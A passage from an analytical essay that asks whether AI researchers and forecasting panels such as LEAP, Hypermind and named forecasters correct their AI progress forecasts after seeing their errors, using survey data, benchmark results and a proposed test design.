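Real respondents seem to have favored round numbers of years. In 2022, the median was exactly 2027, five years after the survey, for 16 of the 32 tasks, and exactly 2032, ten years after, for another six. In 2016, it was exactly ten years away for 15 tasks. If one task's median was ten years later than another's in 2016, it was on average only about two years later in 2022.

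The dates for the three distant tasks moved earlier, by 29 years for proving publishable theorems, 24 years for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition and 14 years for writing a bestselling novel. None of these dates had passed and AI had not achieved any of the tasks, so researchers had no errors on them to correct. Progress in language models may have persuaded researchers to expect the tasks sooner, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for the novel. The shifts could also be due to chance. The 2016 median of 35 years for the Putnam competition comes from 18 people, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 11 to 65 years. Medians this uncertain can be far too high by chance, and the highest ones will tend to fall when a new group answers.

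The correlation between revisions and errors in these data is little evidence of learning, although it would pass the usual test. Across the 11 tasks with arrival dates in Alexander's first table, the correlation is 0.62, and a conventional test gives a p-value of about 0.04. But shuffling the arrival dates among the tasks gives an average covariance of 4.9, compared with the real 4.1, and about four shuffles in five give a covariance at least as large as the real one. An early date given in 2016 makes the error more positive and also leaves more room to move later toward 2027, which is enough to produce the correlation. Most of these errors were also unknown when researchers answered in 2022, because most of the tasks were achieved afterward.

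### Tasks that AI had already achieved

A sharper test compares tasks with similar 2016 dates but different outcomes. Of the nine tasks that the 2016 respondents expected by 2022, AI had achieved two before the 2022 survey. A poker program beat top players in 2019, and in 2021 AI sorted images of unfamiliar objects into classes. A respondent who knew this should have answered "zero years", which would have moved the poker date 3 years later and the image-sorting date 1.5 years later, both to 2022. The dates actually moved 8 and 4.5 years later, respectively.

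| Task | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Move in years | Achieved before the 2022 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | +8 | Yes |
| Group unfamiliar objects | 2020.5 | 2025 | +4.5 | Yes |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | +5 | No |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | +4 | No |
| Beat Atari novices after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | 2027 | +6 | No |
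| Fold laundry | 2021.5 | 2027 | +5.5 | No |
| Provide phone banking | 2022 | 2027 | +5 | No |

If researchers had learned from the outcomes, their dates for the two achieved tasks should have moved less than their dates for the others. They moved slightly more, by an average of 6.3 years against 5.1. Respondents who were only tracking events should also have moved the achieved tasks' dates less, because they would have noticed what happened. So these dates do not show that the 2022 respondents were following the news about these tasks, let alone correcting their method. The dates for the remaining two tasks in the group, sorting long lists and answering factual questions, moved later by 6 and 5.5 years, and according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT managed both within months of the survey.

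Seven tasks are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if the two achieved tasks had moved the least, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 21, since there are 21 ways to choose two tasks from seven. The medians are also uncertain. The spread of the 2016 answers implies a standard error of roughly 0.6 years for poker and 1 year for grouping objects, and the 2022 medians have errors too. Most of the difference comes from poker alone. The dates in the table are not entirely certain either, since Levermore puts the 2016 median for StarCraft at five years, which would be 2021 rather than 2020.

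Respondents who saw an already achieved task on the list may also have assumed that they had misunderstood it. Alexander rejects this explanation because they did no better on five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey, which they had predicted would take between four and ten years. But respondents could have forecast those five tasks badly and still have misread the question about poker, a task AI had already achieved when they took the survey.

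The disagreement over video and speech does not affect this comparison, because the 2016 date for both was 2026. Among the 15 tasks with that date, writing simple Python code is weak evidence that dates did respond to errors. AI had achieved this task by 2021, and its date was the only one of the 15 to move earlier, though only to 2025, which was still four years too late. If the video task also counts as achieved in 2021, it is a counterexample, because its date moved later by a year.

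### Researchers who answered twice

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues came closer to following individual forecasters by surveying all 352 respondents from 2016 again. They received 84 replies. They could match 49 people's answers about high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) to their 2016 answers, and 41 people's answers about particular milestones.

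For high-level machine intelligence, the matched group's date moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years. In a new sample of researchers, who answered a slightly different question, the date was 2060, only two years later than the 2016 survey's 2058. The matched group's 14-year change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that experienced respondents had become more cautious. The change also depended on whether people gave probabilities or dates. Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance of success within 40 years fell from 22 to 10 percent. The 27 who gave dates hardly changed their answers, though their median wait for an even chance fell from 47 years to 40.

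The milestone data come from even fewer people, between one and ten per milestone. In the main analysis, 10 of the 18 milestones moved later and 8 moved earlier, with a median move of 2.8 years later. The constant-distance forecaster would have moved each one 3.35 years later, the time between the surveys. A second way of combining the same answers gives a median of 1.5 years. For working out the physical laws of a virtual world, one method moves the date 12 years earlier and the other 22 years later, though both use the same five people's answers.

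The wording had also changed. In 2016 the question was when a task would be feasible, and in 2019 it was when someone would achieve it and make the result public. Later dates could reflect the harder standard alone. Earlier dates are easier to interpret, because the new wording should have made the dates later.

Even a larger group could not have shown much learning from completed forecasts. Zhang and colleagues judged that AI had achieved only one of the 2016 milestones, poker, before the 2019 survey, and they left it out because it was no longer a question about the future. Respondents could have noticed that some of the other predictions were overdue, but none of the milestones they forecast again had a final error to learn from.

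The new sample also shows convergence. In the main analysis, 13 of 18 milestones had earlier dates than in 2016, and the five that moved later were the five that the 2016 respondents had expected soonest. When Zhang and colleagues used the 2016 survey's averaging method, only 7 of the 18 moved earlier, but the most distant dates still moved much earlier. Both this comparison and the one between 2016 and 2022 start from the same 2016 answers, so they are not fully independent evidence of convergence. If the Putnam date was too late by chance in 2016, it would move earlier in both comparisons.

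### The shift after ChatGPT

By contrast, researchers became more optimistic between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart. The dates for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average move of 1.0 year earlier. The constant-distance forecaster would have moved every task 1.2 years later, and a forecaster who saw only quiet years would also have moved her dates later.

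Grace and colleagues report that the moves had a standard deviation of 2.0 years and that the average had a standard error of 0.18. These figures are inconsistent if the 32 tasks are the observations, because 2.0 / √32 is 0.35. A standard error of 0.18 would require about 123 tasks. Dividing the average move of 1.0 by √32, instead of the standard deviation, also gives 0.18, so the reported figure may be a slip. With a standard error of 0.35, a rough 95 percent interval for the average runs from 0.3 to 1.7 years earlier. The average therefore still differs from zero, and it is even further from the constant-distance prediction. The count of 21 against 11 is weaker evidence by itself, since 32 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 11 percent of the time.

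The 2023 survey included researchers from more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on the answers. For both 2022 and 2023, they fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Alexander combined the answers differently, so their one-year shift is not directly comparable with the three-year shift in his table.

Past errors could explain the new optimism. By autumn 2023, researchers could see that ChatGPT had achieved five of the 2022 survey's tasks between 4.5 and 10 years before their median dates, with an average error of −6.7 years. A researcher who noticed this might reasonably have decided that the field's dates were too late and moved her other dates earlier. She should not have moved them by the full 6.7 years, because she could calculate errors only for tasks that had been achieved early.

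But ChatGPT was also news about AI. A researcher who had never seen the 2022 survey could try ChatGPT, notice that it wrote and explained things well, and expect AI to do other tasks sooner. GPT-4 and several competing systems also came out before the 2023 survey. Most respondents said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first, which is a reason to expect faster progress whether or not old forecasts had failed. ChatGPT's release produced both the errors and the news, and for the same tasks, so the direction of the shift doesn't show which one researchers were responding to.

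The longer-range forecasts make it more likely that researchers were responding to news than to their own errors. Their date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. In the next fourteen months it moved another 13 years earlier, to 2047, and their date for the automation of all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Neither event had happened and neither date was close, so researchers had no errors on these questions to correct. They could have applied lessons from their errors on nearer-term milestones, but only if they connected the two kinds of forecast. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how soon a researcher expected the milestones and how soon she expected human-level machine intelligence.

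## What do repeated AI forecasts since 2025 show?

The surveys of AI researchers mostly drew new respondents each time, so they could not show whether anyone had learned from an error. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people about once a month. It began in June 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project.

### A panel that answers every month

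*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, or waves. The 339 experts who completed at least one survey were 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

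Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it. For many quantities, panelists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and they explain their answers in writing. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and the organisers award prizes for accuracy, so panelists have some reason to care about their errors.

This is a better design for studying learning than the researcher surveys, but most waves ask new questions. Wave 8, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from Wave 1. Some members also leave. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23 percent between the first two waves and by 4 percent between the next two, so comparisons over time have to use only the people who answered both times.

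### An upward shift without an error

Panelists repeatedly forecast how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, using a ten-level scale that the writer Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Panelists give a probability for each level, and the organisers calculate an expected level from these probabilities.

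According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both waves. The experts' average rose by 0.20 (from 7.86 to 8.06), the superforecasters' by 0.39 (from 7.50 to 7.89), and the public's by 0.07. About 74 percent of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15 percent rose by more than one level, and 11 percent fell by more than one.

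Nobody can calculate an error for this question before 2040, so panelists had no error on it to correct. Waiting does not explain the rise either, because a forecast that something will happen before a deadline should drift down a little as time passes without it happening, as with the ten-sided die. The simplest explanation is that panelists saw nine months of AI news and found it more impressive than they had expected. Some may also have noticed that their forecasts on other questions were too low. To test this, a researcher would have to compare each panelist's revision with that panelist's record on resolved questions, and the published summaries of Waves 8, 9 and 10 do not include that comparison.

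Much of the movement in individual forecasts looks like scatter. The average squared change was at least 0.26, since 26 percent of participants moved by more than one level. For a rational forecaster, the expected squared change equals the expected fall in the variance of her forecast. The experts' average probabilities in Wave 8 imply a variance of roughly 1.2 to 1.5, part of which is disagreement between experts. If that variance fell evenly to zero by the end of 2040, nine months would remove about 5 percent of it, or 0.06 to 0.07. The actual movement was around four times as large. The nine months may have been unusually informative, but shared news should push most people in the same direction, and these panelists made large moves in both directions.

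But scatter is a poor explanation for the rise in the averages. If individual changes follow a bell curve, those percentages imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, so the average of 264 such changes has a standard error of only about 0.06.

### Forecasts that events overtook

The error is already known or nearly known for two of the panel's other questions. In Wave 4, in late 2025, panelists predicted the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The error for 2026 is therefore at least +19 points, and AI reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

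The other question concerns the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an even chance of completing. The 80 percent horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability. When Wave 8 opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, while panelists were still answering, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the longest 80 percent horizon had risen by most of the amount that the median expert predicted for the eight months to the end of the year.

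On a second question about the same measure, the median expert gave an even chance of reaching an 8-hour horizon by 2030. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but growth from 3.4 to 8 hours by the end of 2030 means doubling about every three years. The two medians may come from different people, but the panel as a whole seems to have expected a sharp slowdown. If it keeps expecting one after progress exceeds its forecasts several times, its errors will keep the same sign, like those of the expert who never corrected her growth rate.

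### What forecasters could have learned from 2025

The AI Digest, an educational website, surveyed 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025, providing a larger set of resolved forecasts. Respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviewed the results. The last column of the table gives the share of respondents' 80 percent intervals that contained the actual outcome.

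| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
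| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

A respondent who studied this record would find little reason to change her approach to benchmarks. Some forecasts were too high and others too low, and on the five benchmarks the intervals contained the result 81 percent of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should. But all respondents forecast the same seven outcomes, so the percentages are less precise than the number of respondents suggests.

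For revenue, by contrast, the median forecast was far too low and the intervals were too narrow. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for around $6 billion of the error, and underestimated growth accounts for roughly the other $8.6 billion.

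Revenue forecasts for the end of 2026 can help separate tracking from learning. A tracker who starts from $30.4 billion and still expects revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4 would predict about $103 billion. A forecaster who concluded that she had underestimated growth and adopted the actual multiple of nearly 4.8 would predict about $144 billion. She should also widen her interval for revenue more than her intervals for benchmarks. News about AI spending could also lead forecasters to predict the higher growth rate, so their written reasons would help distinguish this from learning.

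Forecasts for the FrontierMath benchmark show how quickly predictions can move before any of them have been proved wrong. When OpenAI announced its o3 model, the best reported score jumped from 2 to about 24 percent. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was around 30 percent below the eventual result, and the median afterward was around 10 percent above it. Respondents were reacting to the higher starting score, and may have overreacted slightly.

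### Contests from 2021 to 2023

In an earlier case, Jacob Steinhardt's research group returned to the forecasting platform Hypermind after forecasters there made a very large error. Hypermind pays forecasters for accuracy, and in August 2021 the group offered prizes on it for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reports that forecasters expected 12.7 percent on MATH, which consists of competition problems, and the result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was about 68 percent. Progress was also faster than expected on a video benchmark, but slower on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images.

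Hypermind's forecasters then revised in the direction of their error. By July 2022, their median for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5 percent, about 15 points above their previous forecast. In a regression, this would look like strong learning from an error of 11 points, but the new forecast was only about 4.5 points above the latest score. Steinhardt had pointed out publicly that combining two existing models would probably give 74.2 percent. In Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the actual result is again far above Hypermind's range, so the forecasters had mainly moved their starting point. The comparison is imperfect because old forecasts may have stayed in the average and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could give. On MATH, the second result did fall within the forecasters' range.

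Steinhardt's own record looks more like learning. In 2021, he thought the forecasts for MATH were surprisingly high. After those forecasts proved too low, he published his own for 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had clearly changed his expectations, but two outcomes are little evidence, and the Metaculus crowd did about as well on the same date. Both he and the crowd could start from the 50.3 percent score on MATH, which nobody had expected a year earlier.

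One participant in another tournament in 2022 explicitly used the contest's forecasting record, citing the gap between the 12.7 percent forecast and the 50.3 percent result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The errors were other people's, but this reasoning is error correction rather than tracking. By contrast, the superforecasters in that tournament initially saw only a 5 percent chance that MATH scores would exceed 55 percent by 2024, because they had missed the new result. Their final forecasts were much higher, mainly showing that they had caught up with the news.

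### Two forecasters who reversed direction

Named forecasters can be more informative than a panel median because changes in panel membership cannot affect their dates. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, have for years given median dates for AGI. They helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and progress accelerates. When a forecast gives only a year, the table uses the middle of that year.

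| Forecaster | Period | Change in median date | Advance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027, unchanged | 0 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 to January 2026 | 2028 to December 2030 | 3.3 |
| Lifland | July 2022 to April 2025 | 2050 to 2031 | −6.9 |
| Lifland | April 2025 to January 2026 | 2031 to the start of 2035 | 4.7 |

Waiting alone cannot explain these rates. The fastest baseline for a milestone that has not arrived had an advance rate of 2, which would move a date by a year and a half in nine months. Kokotajlo's date moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. Only news or a change of method can produce a negative rate. Rounding also affects the rates over such short periods. If Lifland's "2031" meant the end of that year, his rate in the last row would be 4.0.

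Their stated reasons involve several kinds of revision. Lifland attributed his move to 2033 in July 2025 partly to evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down, which is news. He also cited corrections to the mathematical model behind his forecasts. These changed his forecasting rule, but finding a mistake in a model is different from finding a pattern in past errors. His move to 2035 in November followed early results from a new model. Kokotajlo said that month that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Comparing a past prediction with what happened is closer to error correction, but a tracker would also move her date later after a slow year.

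Lifland gave the clearest statement of error correction much earlier, in July 2022, when he moved his median from 2060 to 2050 and explained that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. His own forecast for MATH had missed by even more than Hypermind's. He used an error on one question to revise his answer to another that would not resolve for decades. But the jump in the MATH score was also important news, and someone who had not made that error could have revised their forecast in the same way.

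Both men had moved their dates earlier again by April 2026. This reversal fits a forecaster who follows the pace of progress, moving dates later after a slow period and earlier after a fast one. Other forecasters who publish repeated dates mostly moved them later during 2025 and earlier in the first months of 2026. Their track records differed, so shared news explains the common timing better than many separate reviews of past errors. The reversal doesn't prove that either man failed to learn, because a forecaster can learn and still reverse direction when the evidence changes.

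The Metaculus crowd also moved its AGI date later during 2025, after a long shift toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's medians for its weaker and stronger definitions of AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five. If that took five years, the date moved roughly 40 years earlier, an advance rate of about −8. Over shorter periods, it is harder to rule out that a median moved later only because time passed without AGI arriving. Over the eleven months from August 2025 to July 2026, the constant-hazard forecaster would move her median 0.9 years later, and the two forecasters with unknown hazards would move theirs 1.3 and 1.8 years later. A Metaculus median that moved later by less than these amounts could still reflect encouraging news. The median can also move without anyone changing their mind, because volunteers join and leave.

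### Errors that depend on the measuring stick

All of these comparisons assume that researchers can measure the outcome. The MATH result of 50.3 percent appeared on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the paper had come out one day later, the forecasters' error would have been −6 points instead of +38, and they would have had reason to expect slower progress.

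Rules about which results count can have a similar effect. The best eligible MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, but the same paper contained a method that scored about 10 points higher using training data that the rules did not allow. Readers commenting on Steinhardt's review also argued about later scores from models with access to a calculator. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a comparable case from LEAP. In Wave 9, forecasters predicted when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models were already public. A forecaster who had expected this sort of intervention would not be credited with a correct forecast.

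Forecast errors are noisy when the test is small. A reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute article that the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the median forecast of 14 percent was equivalent to about two, so the 19-point error amounts to three problems. If the 15 problems are a random sample of similar ones, the score has a standard error of about 12 points.

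Benchmarks also change after people have made their forecasts. The maintainers of OSWorld revised most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI later raised the final score in its review from 66.3 to 72.6 percent, which increased the forecasters' error from about 6 points to about 13. On FrontierMath, the error can depend on which starting score forecasters use. The published starting score of about 24 percent came from OpenAI's own tests, while o3 scored at most 18.7 percent in Epoch AI's tests. A respondent who expected a gain of 16 points would have predicted 40 percent from the published score and looked almost perfect, but would have predicted 34.7 percent from Epoch AI's score and been 6 points too low.

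Changing the version of a test can change the measured growth rate. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had measured with both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one. An eightfold increase on the old version would appear as a twelvefold increase on the new one, so someone who correctly predicted the eightfold increase would seem to have underestimated growth by a third. The 95 percent interval for the 1.206 estimate is 1.021 to 1.390, so the increase on the new version could be anywhere from eightfold to eighteenfold. Costa also found that METR's measurements supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his collection, so an error in one set of tasks could affect many forecasters' records at once.

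The figures that panelists receive can be wrong. For a question about the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI, LEAP gave panelists a starting value of 2 percent, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version estimated 1.6 to 6.6 percent, with a midpoint of 4.1. The median expert predicted 18 percent by 2030, nine times the original value. If she learned the new midpoint and kept the same multiple, she would raise her forecast to 37 percent. Neither AI progress nor a forecast error would have caused this large revision.

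Some questions ask what the panel itself will believe instead of relying on outside measurements. Wave 1 included a question about which of three scenarios, from slow to rapid AI progress, panelists would say best described the world in 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that respondents may have answered about AI progress instead of their colleagues' future opinions. The organisers reworded their report but maintained that the issue did not affect its main findings. The ambiguity is serious for a study of learning, because an error on such a question could reflect a mistake about AI progress or about the panel's opinions.

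### A test for this panel

LEAP could still test for learning while the project is running, but Waves 9 and 10 mostly added new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for instance, describes forecasts of disease deaths in 2050 and life expectancy in 2100, whose errors will be known far too late for such a test. The organisers should instead ask the same set of about ten questions every January, with outcomes each December. Suitable subjects include METR's 80 percent horizon, scores on a frozen set of programming problems, AI company revenue and data-centre capacity. Each question should cover the coming December and two later dates, so that researchers can calculate the growth rate a panelist assumes.

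The time-horizon forecasts show why the later dates are necessary. Suppose the median expert expects 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours at the end of 2030, with steady growth in between, and the actual horizon at the end of 2026 is 6.8 hours. The table gives four possible responses, with the gain applied to her error of one doubling.

| Response to the result | New forecast for the end of 2028 | New date for 8 hours |
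|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 5.2 hours | end of 2030 |
| Tracks with a gain of 0.5 | 7.4 hours | spring 2029 |
| Tracks with a gain of 1 | 10.4 hours | autumn 2027 |
| Tracks with a gain of 1 and raises growth to one doubling a year | 27 hours | spring 2027 |

A tracker with a gain of 1 moves her forecast date for 8 hours about three years earlier without changing her growth rate. Raising the growth rate moves that date by only another half year, but it more than doubles her forecast for the end of 2028. The test should therefore use the ratio of forecasts for two later dates, because a tracker who shifts both forecasts by the same proportion leaves that ratio unchanged, whatever her gain.

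That tracker, with some scatter in her answers, is the null model to register in advance. The organisers could estimate the scatter by asking some panelists the same questions again a week later. Errors in the AGI date forecasts can't be measured for years, so the null for that question is the change expected from time passing without AGI. In Wave 8, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If she spread the probability before 2039 evenly over those years, a year without AGI would move her median to about 2050.6. A larger shift in spring 2027, or a shift to an earlier date, would need another explanation.

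Before each outcome is known, panelists should also commit to how they would revise their later forecasts. Researchers could ask, "If the longest horizon at the end of 2027 is twice your forecast, what will you predict for the end of 2028 and the end of 2029?" Some existing LEAP forecasts could serve a similar purpose. In Wave 9, the median expert predicted that Americans would report $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. A figure of $31 billion should therefore make rapid progress look more likely. Suppose a panelist gives slow progress a 28 percent chance and rapid progress 23 percent, the experts' averages in Wave 1, and expects losses to vary around each prediction with a standard deviation of $5 billion. If reported losses are $31 billion, the rapid scenario's share of the two scenarios' combined probability should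 rise from 45 to 63 percent. If panelists gave full ranges for each scenario, researchers would not have to assume the standard deviation.

The organisers should also show a randomly chosen half of the panel their own past forecasts and errors, and show everyone the same outcomes and recent news. Both halves would face the same surprises, so the small number of independent outcomes would matter less. If all 264 matched panelists took part, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between the two groups' revised growth rates. Some panelists who weren't shown their old forecasts would remember them anyway, which would make the difference smaller.

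The organisers should fix the version of each benchmark, the rules for eligible scores and the source of the starting value before anyone makes a forecast. If a benchmark has to change, its maintainers should run the same systems on both versions. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent change in METR's growth scale would take about 31 systems, but only seven were available for the last revision.
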